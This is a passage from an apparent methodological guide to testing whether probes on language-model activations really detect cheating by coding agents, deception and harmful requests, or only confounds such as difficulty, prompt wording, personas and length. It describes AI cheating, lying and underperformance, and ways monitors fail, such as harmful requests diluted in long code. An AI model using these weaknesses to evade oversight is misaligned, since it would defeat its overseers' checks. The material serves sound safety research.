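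### Comparing a feature with a difficulty probe

In the last row of the idealised table, a perfect cheating probe predicts difficulty with an AUROC of 0.80, so the team can't dismiss its feature just because it scores higher on hard problems. Checking only honest attempts separates the two explanations. On those attempts, the perfect cheating probe's AUROC for difficulty falls to 0.50, while the difficulty probe's stays at 1.00.

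Comparing the direction of the cheating probe with that of a difficulty probe can mislead. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose cheating (c) and difficulty (d) are unrelated, and a model has two activations, h₁ = c + d and h₂ = d. The best cheating probe computes h₁ − h₂, which equals c, and the best difficulty probe uses h₂ alone. Their weights are (1, −1) and (0, 1), so the cosine is −0.71 even though the two probes' scores are unrelated.

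In this example, the cheating probe uses h₂ only to cancel the difficulty in h₁. Mehrafarin and Konstas found signs of the same cancellation in their probes. The weights had a median cosine of only 0.30 (Llama) or 0.23 (Qwen) with the probe's activation pattern, which describes how the activations vary with the probe's score. That pattern almost matched the difference between the two groups' average activations. The weights also changed more when the researchers refitted the probe on different questions. Differences of averages are more stable, but in the example they are (1, 0) for cheating and (1, 1) for difficulty, which have a cosine of 0.71.

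A cosine near zero isn't conclusive either, because a model may encode difficulty along many directions. Ishraq and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis. It is safer to compare the two probes' scores on the same honest attempts, and to test whether the cheating score improves on a baseline that includes the difficulty probe's score.

### When the activations contain the random labels

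Accuracy on a control task depends on the model as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn the random labels, so that control accuracy would measure the probe's capacity. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the word-tag control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. If the assumption were right, accuracy should have been similar on both, but on the random copy it fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a neural network.

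Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a probe can identify the word from the activations. Low selectivity may mean that the probe memorises too easily, or that the model represents word identity clearly. The same ambiguity arises when each problem is given one random label, since an agent's activations may make the problem easy to identify. It matters less when labels are shuffled within each problem, because that control score is meant to include everything the activations contain about the problem.

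Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the labels are to learn as well as how accurately a probe predicts them. Imagine that two people have the same activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the method:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without using a probe.
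2. Both people fit the same probe to the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next, larger block.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every label.

A label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave it. That is 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5, and 3.3 bits at 0.1. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

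description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

where the sum covers all the later labels. A simple pattern makes the total short, because the probe picks it up from a few examples. Labels that the probe must memorise one by one stay expensive for much longer.

On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, a standard probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. On the next layer, the random tags took 515,000 bits and the real ones 96,000. This description length also varied much less than accuracy with the size of the probe and the random seed.

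Measuring description length doesn't remove the confound, because difficulty is a simple pattern too. In the idealised example, a fitted difficulty probe would need about 0.72 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for guessing. The team can combine the two methods by computing the description length for both the real labels and the within-problem shuffle. The difficulty probe would need 0.72 bits per label for each, whereas the cheating probe would need almost none for the real labels and about 0.90 for the shuffled ones.

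### Networks with random weights

A different control keeps the real labels but replaces the agent with a copy that has random weights. The team runs the same transcripts through the copy and fits the probe to its activations. These activations still carry information about the words in the input, so the control measures how well a probe can do without anything the agent learned in training.

In Li, Cotterell and Sachan's tests, a linear probe for real part-of-speech tags was 89.6% accurate on GPT-2 and 38.8% accurate on the random copy. Always guessing the most common tag would give 12.6%. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained representations of individual words and randomised only the layers above, so their comparison measures what those layers add. Accuracy was 95.7% on the random version and 97.8% on the trained one. The difference in description length was larger, with 294,000 bits for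 the random version and 192,000 for the trained one.

Training doesn't always help. In Zare's study, one trained network classified recordings from people with and without dementia or mild impairment with an AUROC of 0.570, while a copy with random weights reached 0.667. On seizure detection, the trained network scored higher, with 0.793 compared to 0.691.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely test claims about a model's internals against randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reproduces the problem with a randomly initialised language model, where a probe on the activations predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. For a formal test, researchers can fit probes to N randomly initialised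 copies of a model and count the number b that do at least as well as the probe on the trained model. The p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1), so 19 copies that all do worse give 0.05.

A large advantage over random copies shows that training made the labels easier to predict, but training could have done this by making difficulty easier to predict. The team should therefore repeat the within-problem shuffle on the trained model, whatever the result with the random copies.

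### Random features in sparse autoencoders

Instead of fitting a probe, the team might search a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for an entry that is active when the agent cheats. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these dictionaries depend on learning by comparing fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at their random starting values or could move only a limited distance from them.

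The restricted versions scored close to the trained autoencoders on standard benchmarks: 0.87 versus 0.90 for how well a language model could describe what activates an entry, 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single entry, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing facts in the model's output. Chance may therefore explain much of why an entry has a convincing name and predicts the matching concept.

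These figures overstate how well the random versions did. The strongest version could still learn, because it could adjust its directions as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. When the researchers froze the directions, the fact-editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Concept detection, the benchmark closest to what the coding team wants to do, was affected least. In one comparison, completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained dictionary.

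Trained autoencoders may also tie with random dictionaries partly because the benchmarks are too crude to detect an advantage. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran the benchmarks on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. On the concept-detection test, scores from two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. On two other benchmarks in the same suite, scores could fall as an autoencoder trained.

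A large dictionary also makes it easier to find an entry that predicts cheating by luck. Korznikov and colleagues tested one dictionary with 73,728 entries. If a team searches that many useless, independent entries using 50 cheating and 50 honest attempts, the best will have an AUROC of about 0.75 by luck. The team can detect this by testing the entry on new attempts, where its AUROC will fall back to about 0.5. But some random directions do partly line up with cheating or difficulty, and those keep predicting on new attempts.

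The team should therefore use the same attempts to choose the best entry from a random dictionary of the same size, then compare its within-problem AUROC on new problems with that of the best entry from the original dictionary.

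## Test sets that separate deception and harm from their rivals

The coding team's attempts come from ordinary runs, in which cheating is more common on hard tasks. The team can instead build a test set in which every cheating attempt is at an easy task and every honest attempt is at a hard one. On that set, a probe that detects cheating scores above 0.5 and a probe that detects difficulty scores below it. In Jayabahu's game, the true answer and the prescribed answer were likewise opposites whenever a rival asked.

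A team can draw a reversed test set, with cheating on easy tasks and honest work on hard ones, from attempts it already has, but only if it can reliably tell easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose the agent cheats on 20% of attempts at easy tasks and 80% of attempts at hard ones, and the team sorts the tasks by a noisy pass rate. If it sorts 90% of them correctly, a probe that detects only difficulty gets an AUROC of 0.31 on the reversed set, which is below chance, as it should be. If it sorts 70% correctly, the same probe gets 0.63 and seems to detect cheating, because most of the cheating on supposedly easy tasks comes from misclassified hard tasks. A safer method is to write a standard and a hard version of each task, as Thaman did, and compare cheating on the standard version with honest work on the hard version of the same task.

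### A two-by-two for difficulty

A test set for deception needs four groups: honest and deceptive answers to easy questions, and honest and deceptive answers to hard ones. The team can build it in four steps:

1. Sort the questions into easy and hard by something other than this model's success, such as the number of steps in the solution or the pass rates of other models.
2. Ask the model each question several times under a neutral prompt, and keep only the questions it answers correctly every time.
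3. Collect an honest and a deceptive answer to every remaining question.
4. Score all the answers with a probe fitted on other data, and compute the AUROC for different pairs of groups.

The second step removes most honest mistakes, as it did for Cooney and colleagues, but it also changes what "hard" means. The model can answer every remaining question, so a hard question is now one that takes more work or defeats weaker models. If the sceptic worries that the probe detects when a question is too hard for the model, the team needs questions that the model sometimes fails. It could keep only those attempts in which the written reasoning reaches the right answer before the model gives a wrong one. A test for cheating doesn't need this step, because the label comes from the agent's code.

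The table gives the expected AUROC of three idealised probes. The mixed probe's score rises by one unit for a lie and by two units for a hard question, plus random noise with a standard deviation of one.

| Comparison | Difficulty probe | Deception probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies on hard questions, honest answers to easy ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Lies on easy questions, honest answers to hard ones | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
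| Lies and honest answers at equal difficulty | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| All lies and all honest answers | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The mixed probe's 0.24 shows that difficulty affects its score more than deception does. The probe still responds to deception, since it gets 0.76 when difficulty is equal. A team should therefore report all four comparisons.

The two-by-two separates deception only from difficulty. If the team gets its lies by instructing the model to lie, the instruction coincides with lying on easy and hard questions alike. The team can avoid this by sampling a single prompt many times and keeping both honest and deceptive answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions. They kept a question only if the model chose the same letter in all ten attempts, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. They sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times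 and kept the questions that drew both honest and deceptive answers, which left between 197 and 601 questions per model. For the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, their best-performing type of probe separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly.

Difficulty can't explain that result, because both answers came from the same question and prompt. But every deceptive answer followed the hint and every honest one ignored it, so the probe may detect that something swayed the model. Sorting these questions by difficulty would complete the two-by-two but wouldn't rule out that explanation.

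### Probes fitted to honest and dishonest prompts

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) presents the best-known deception probes. The main method puts the same true statements after two prompts, one asking the model to pretend to be honest and the other asking it to pretend to be deceptive. A linear probe learns to tell which prompt preceded each statement. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

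Since the statements are identical, only the prompts distinguish the two labels, and their wording matters a great deal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* fitted 2,000 probes of this type to Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, layers, facts and choice of tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, while the layer, the facts and the choice of tokens explained 2.7%, 2.5% and 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how varied the prompts were. The full pool included seven prompt pairs about behaviour other than deception, which would have widened the spread if the 2,000 probes drew on them.

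With Goldowsky-Dill's original prompts, the Gemma probe averaged 0.689 over ten datasets. It scored 0.374 on a dataset in which the model, under pressure, contradicts facts it knows. A prompt pair about lying under pressure raised that score to 0.697. Picking the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, but a team with no known examples of its model lying can't choose prompts that way. These scores show that "the deception direction" depends heavily on which sentence a researcher used to ask for deception. They don't contradict the 0.96, because the original tests used a much larger model than Gemma 2 9B.

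### Earlier probes under a shared persona

The most thorough reversed tests for deception are in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026), which evaluates eight earlier probes on falsehoods that a model tells in character. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Harry Potter wizard. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, meaning the answer it gives as an ordinary assistant. To establish that belief, they asked each question five times under an assistant prompt and discarded questions that the model got wrong. The final set has 1,486 questions, each with one true and one false answer from every model.

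A model that speaks in character may not be deceiving anyone. The test checks whether a probe still marks a statement as false when the character would call it true.

At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, and most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. On Llama, Goldowsky-Dill's instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A probe from Cooney and colleagues, which reads the activations after the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

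The true answers were now text the model had not written under that prompt, which might have confused the probes. To check, the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt instead. The same two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991, so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation.

After a persona prompt, the true answer is less likely than the false one, contradicts the character's beliefs and disobeys the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each of these rivals:

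- *Likelihood.* The model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After a run of mostly wrong answers, the false answer to the next question is more likely than the true one.
- *Persona belief.* The prompt says that a character privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the character free to give either answer.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the format, and "[11]" is wrong but follows it. Other prompts ask for round brackets, so that neither shape always marks the right answer.

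The table gives some of the AUROCs for Llama and names each earlier probe after its developers. Zou's probe also contrasts honest and untruthful instructions. Cundy's was trained on true and false replies to the same prompt, and the Marks/Bürger probe was trained on true and false statements.

| Probe | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
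| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Zou | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Cooney, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Marks/Bürger, chat version | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Repaired training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

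On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 for compliance. The exception, a third probe by Goldowsky-Dill that contrasts "Yes" and "No" in reply to "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956. But with the original prompts it scored only 0.196, ranking most lies the wrong way round.

These probes were trained mostly on data in which the honest answer was also the obedient one. Still, the compliance test doesn't show that they ignore truth. The true answer goes against the prompt both in that test and under the shared persona, but Cundy's probe tracked obedience more closely in the test (0.032) and truth more closely under the persona (0.901). Compliance scores also varied by model, and a probe fitted to Cundy's data scored 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4.

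### Repairing the training set

Von Klinski and colleagues then changed the data but kept the probe linear. They started with the true and false statements used for the Marks/Bürger probe and added yes-or-no questions with a prompt that demands the wrong answer, such as an instruction to say "No" whatever the question. The data include both answers, labelled as correct or incorrect. The models assigned more than 99% probability to the demanded wrong answer, so in these examples the correct answer is both unlikely and contrary to the prompt.

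The researchers designed the new probe's data so that the probe would pass the three tests, so, as they acknowledge, its perfect scores are not surprising. The persona results are better evidence because the data used to fit the probe contained no personas. Under the shared persona, the new probe scored 0.976 on Llama and 0.988 on Gemma 4, compared with 0.885 and 0.215 for the Marks/Bürger probe. The new data also covered an extra topic, chemical symbols, but leaving it out made almost no difference on Llama.

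Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona, so something those tests don't cover must be affecting it. The repaired probe also has weaknesses. It scored 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3, and it performed worst on fictional characters on every model.

None of these tests can distinguish a probe for factual truth from a probe for the model's beliefs. The researchers discarded the questions that the model got wrong, so the true answer is always the one the model believes by default, and both probes would get the same scores. Separating them requires cases where the model is sincerely wrong, like the endorsed wrong answers in Lu's experiment. The tests also provide little evidence about hard questions, because the model can answer every question in them.

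### The best evidence for deception probes

The strongest results in favour of such probes come from the same study as the hint test. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted their probes to FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. It has equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, and they controlled it for length and number of messages. About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the label depends on whether the reply to it is true:

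| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Deceptive |
| False | Yes | Deceptive |
| False | No | Honest |

With equal numbers of all four, neither a false first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label. This also helps control for difficulty, because although models may give more false answers to hard questions, a false first answer is no more likely than a true one to come with a deceptive label.

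When they apply a probe, Hollinsworth and colleagues often append the follow-up question twice, once with each reply, and subtract:

contrast = score after "Yes" − score after "No"

Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything that raises both by the same amount, such as a hard task that adds two units to the probe's score whatever the reply. The coding team could compute this contrast with a question about whether the agent solved the task honestly. The subtraction won't remove an effect of difficulty on the gap between the scores, which might arise if the agent is less sure after a long struggle whether what it did counts as cheating.

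The result that is hardest to explain away comes from a test in which the same denial was a lie from one fine-tuned model and true from another. The probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. In the second test, where a single model gave both kinds of denial, the highest AUROC was 0.997, for a model trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers only, when it was talking to such customers.

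However, the model's own reply to the follow-up question did about as well as the probe. Across the eight models in that test, the probability of admitting the lie had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The probe does seem to detect whether the model is lying, but perhaps no better than asking the model would.

These results are compatible with the failures under a shared persona, because the earlier probes learned from narrow data in which honesty, obedience and likelihood mostly went together. FIBS separates more of these properties. But length and message count are not the same as difficulty, so a team that fits a probe to FIBS should still run the two-by-two.

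### Factual errors and familiar subjects

A probe for factual errors may instead be detecting whether the model knows anything about the subject, a rival explanation close to difficulty. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as ones stating where a named person was born. It got 3,506 right. To divide the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they attributed the error to a learned association. For example, a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago may say that he was born there. The other errors depended little on the subject.

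Existing detectors distinguished errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 when the errors did not come from a learned association, but 0.48 to 0.69 when they did. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and only indirectly whether the result is true.

Part of this contrast is expected, because the researchers chose one group of errors for its resemblance to correct answers. But they also found the resemblance when they disrupted other parts of the computation, which they hadn't used to label the errors.

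A pooled score would hide the problem because errors from learned associations make up only 16% of the total. A detector with AUROCs in these ranges would still score between 0.80 and 0.89 overall. The share of errors that come from associations also rises with the subject's popularity, from about 1% for the least-visited subjects on Wikipedia to 29% for the most popular. A detector tested on obscure people would therefore do worse when users asked about famous ones, even with the same model and probe.

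### Trigger words, format and refusal

Harmfulness probes can score very well on familiar data by relying on the wording of prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but detected between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two unseen datasets.

A badly placed threshold could produce such figures even if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. But the threshold alone can't explain why some probes flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. One probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged 10.2% of an unseen harmless collection, compared with 1.2% of one harmful collection and none of the other.

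The paper found that the probes were using vocabulary and format. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar data, which suggests that vocabulary was enough to classify that data. On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time. They also flagged most of the harmless rewrites that kept the grammar of a harmful prompt, but correctly passed 83% to 100% of them after a second rewrite changed the phrasing.

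Matched sentences can hold the vocabulary almost constant. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, paired harmful statements with safe ones that differ by the word "not". As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". A probe that responds to the meaning should do worse with the string, while one that responds to an extra word should not. Scores fell only in models whose activations had consistently separated harmful from safe statements. A set like this needs some pairs in which "not" makes the sentence harmful, or a probe can predict the label from the presence of "not" alone.

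Refusal differs from the other rivals because it is something the model does. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a probe fitted to those two groups could be detecting either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, added harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the last token of the user's request, but resembled those for other accepted requests at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

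A team could therefore get either a harmfulness probe or a refusal probe from the same labels by reading the model's activations a few tokens earlier or later. The choice matters in practice. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that a detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 reached 75% accuracy on harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

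The low cosine has to be compared with a baseline. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that at the last token before the reply, the activations of four models vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions often overlap by chance. In OLMo-3, a cosine had to exceed 0.41 to be distinguishable from chance overlap. The cosine between the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgement was 0.10, so there was no sign of a link. But a different measure of overlap failed at that token, because it could not detect the relation between directions known to encode moral content.

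### Harm hidden in a long prompt

Length can also mislead a harmfulness probe, depending on how the probe combines token scores. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of short cyberattack requests. It missed 99.13% when they placed such requests in or around a huge body of ordinary code.

Suppose each of the 1,000 tokens in a harmful request scores +4, and each token of ordinary code scores −1. If the request is surrounded by 899,000 tokens of code, the average score is −0.99, almost the same as for code alone.

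Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution but creates the opposite bias. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold by accident, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts. A compromise is to take a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and use the highest of these averages. This missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged only 1.23% of the long harmless prompts. Another type of probe, trained on long prompts, missed 1.34% and flagged 1.17%, at 22 times the training cost.

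The coding team could create its own difficulty confound by taking the highest score in each transcript. Hard tasks produce longer transcripts, so this maximum will tend to be higher on hard tasks even if the feature's direction has nothing to do with difficulty.

### What transfer to new data can show

A change in prompt length is one example of distribution shift, which is any difference between a probe's training data and the data it is later applied to. Researchers often test for it by training a probe on one dataset and applying it to another. Deception probes have had mixed results. In one small study, an independent researcher took responses that Goldowsky-Dill's team had collected from the 70B Llama model and ran them through five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The mean AUROC was about 0.9 on new examples from the same dataset and 0.468 across 30 transfers to a different one.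 On all five models, probes trained on role-play tended to rank the examples of deliberate underperformance backwards, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

The small models had not written the responses themselves, so this result is weak evidence about the original probe. The backward ranking also depended on which tokens the probe used. In a follow-up on one of the models, the AUROC was 0.221 for a probe that averaged over the whole response and 0.577 for one that used only the last four tokens.

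Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found an even stronger reversal in Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. In one of their test sets, the model lies by denying that it knows how to do something dangerous. Five types of probe fitted to other data scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on this set, while a probe fitted to half of the set scored 0.94 to 0.95 on the other half. A denial of dangerous knowledge sounds cautious and well behaved, and the transferred probes may have learned to score answers that sound this way as honest. The probe fitted within the set shows that the activations distinguish the lies from the honest answers, but it could be using any difference between them.

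Poor transfer is a warning that the probe has learned something specific to its data. Good transfer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second dataset may have the same confound. Take a probe that detects only difficulty, and suppose that 80% of the lies and 20% of the honest answers in its own dataset concern hard questions. Its AUROC in any dataset depends only on those two shares:

| Dataset | Lies on hard questions | Honest answers to hard questions | AUROC |
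|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| New, same pattern | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| New, no relation | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| New, reversed | 20% | 80% | 0.20 |

The probe transfers perfectly to the first new dataset, even though it does not detect lying. New topics, wording and format would make this transfer look more impressive, but it still would not show that the probe detects lying.

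The underperformance data in the small study contain a confound of this kind. The questions come from a general knowledge test and a test of dangerous knowledge, and most of the deceptive answers are to the dangerous questions. A question's source test alone predicts deception with an AUROC of 0.946. A probe that detected dangerous topics would therefore do well on these data, and on any other dataset in which models lie mainly about dangerous topics.

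Before choosing a second dataset, a team should therefore calculate how well difficulty, length, topic and the other rivals predict the label in it. The most useful dataset is one where a rival that predicted the label in the original data has an AUROC of 0.5 or below. If the coding team's feature keeps its AUROC of 0.85 on tasks where difficulty alone scores 0.3, difficulty can't explain that result. If difficulty also scores 0.8 on the new tasks, the confound is still present, and the test does little to show whether the feature detects anything else.

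## Causal tests and what they can show

None of the tests so far changes the agent's activations, so a feature could pass all of them and still have no effect on cheating. To support the strongest claim on the team's list, that the model uses the feature, the team has to change the activations and see whether the agent then cheats more or less often.

### Three ways to intervene

Let h be the activations at one token and layer, and let v be the feature's direction, scaled to length 1.

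**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Adding αv to the model's activation h, where v is the feature's unit-length direction, changes the feature's activity, h·v, by exactly α. If cheating becomes more common when α is positive and less common when it is negative, something along that direction affects cheating under the tested conditions, though it may not be the property the feature is named after. If cheating doesn't change, the change in activity may have been too small or made at the wrong layer, or the model may encode the property along many directions at once.

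**Ablation** removes whatever lies along the direction:

h ← h − (h·v)v

Removing the direction v from the activation h makes h·v zero. If this changes cheating more than removing a random direction does, the model was relying on something v carried. If cheating doesn't change, the model didn't need v at that layer for that task. It may have used the same information in an earlier layer, or have a second copy elsewhere.

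**Swapping** copies activations from run A into run B. The team can copy the whole vector, or only the part along the feature:

h_B ← h_A

h_B ← h_B + [(h_A − h_B)·v]v

If B then behaves more like A, the copied activations contained information that affects the behaviour. Copying the whole vector shows where that information is but not what it is, because everything else at that location is copied too. If B doesn't change, the information may also be present at other locations.

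Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, used whole-vector swaps to find out whether a model's answers and its confidence come from the same parts of the network. They asked a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", then ran it again with zeros in place of the name's input. In a third run they kept the zeros but restored the activations at one location from the first run. They compared the three runs using

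share restored = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the restored run, restoration recovers a 0.5 share of the lost probability. The same share was also calculated for the confidence of a probe that estimates whether the model knows the answer. Across eight models, tested mostly on factual recall, accuracy and the probe's confidence largely responded to the same interventions. They responded differently when the answer appeared in the question. For a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" made the right answer less likely but raised the probe's confidence.

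### Accurate signals that the model does not use

Researchers turned to interventions because a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. Yet probes on the trained networks distinguished past from present tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, about the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since accuracy was only 60% to 63% in networks that started with random ones.

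Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used repeated ablation to test directly whether BERT, an early language model, uses a given property. They fitted a linear probe for the property, removed the probe's direction, fitted another probe to what remained, and continued until no probe could do better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it had done about 94% of the time before any removal.

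| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could detect the start of a phrase fairly well (guessing gives 59%), but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information clearly did. Removing grammatical relations caused the largest loss, but most of it came from the number of directions removed, since removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removing the property.

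In this test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. A signal that a model does not use in one task may therefore have a small effect in another.

Ablation can also remove more than its target. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that even under conditions chosen to favour learning a single concept, a probe gave some weight to other features. Removing such a probe's direction also removes part of those features. If the coding team's direction partly encodes difficulty, ablating it might reduce cheating because later layers can no longer detect that the task is hard.

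Elazar and colleagues checked whether removing labels from the network had also removed other useful information. They gave the labels back as a separate input and retrained the network's last part. Word accuracy recovered to 97% for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

The team also has to choose the steering vector carefully, because the best direction for detecting a property may be a bad one for changing it. In the earlier example, h₁ = c + d and h₂ = d, where c is cheating and d is difficulty. Adding the best cheating probe's weights, (1, −1), raises h₁ and lowers h₂, which strengthens the cheating signal but also weakens the difficulty signal. The average difference between cheating and honest attempts at the same task is (1, 0), and adding it changes only the cheating signal. The team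 should therefore steer with this within-task difference and use the probe's weights only for detection.

A feature that the model doesn't use can still be good for detecting cheating, but the team would have no reason to expect that suppressing it would stop the cheating.

### Steering along a difficulty direction

Suppose steering along the team's feature raises the cheating rate. The sceptic can reply that steering towards "hard" might raise it too, because hard tasks cause cheating. A change in the bad outcome shows that the direction has an effect, but not which property it represents.

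In Lugoloobi and Russell's experiment, the bad outcome is a wrong answer. They steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, along a direction fitted only to human difficulty scores. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty. Steering towards "hard" generally lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, although a small push in that direction raised accuracy on the hard ones. If the same vector had come from a probe for wrong answers, a researcher could have presented these results as proof of a "failure feature".

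"Difficulty" may not be the right name for this direction. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, while the model steered towards "easy" wrote some code and got the right answer. On most questions, steering towards "easy" made the responses shorter and increased the amount of code. The direction may work by breaking loops or by encouraging the model to write code. Steering equally strongly in a random direction might break some loops too, so a comparison with random directions is needed to show how much of the improvement depends on this one.

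Ishraq and colleagues included that comparison in a preregistered test. They took their difficulty direction from probes that predict how long Qwen3.5-4B will reason about a problem. They added it to every prompt token at layer 15, at a size of two standard deviations of the activations along that direction. On 60 problems with two attempts each, they measured the probes' readings in later layers and the actual length of the reasoning.

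| Push | Change in later probe readings | Change in log reasoning length (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
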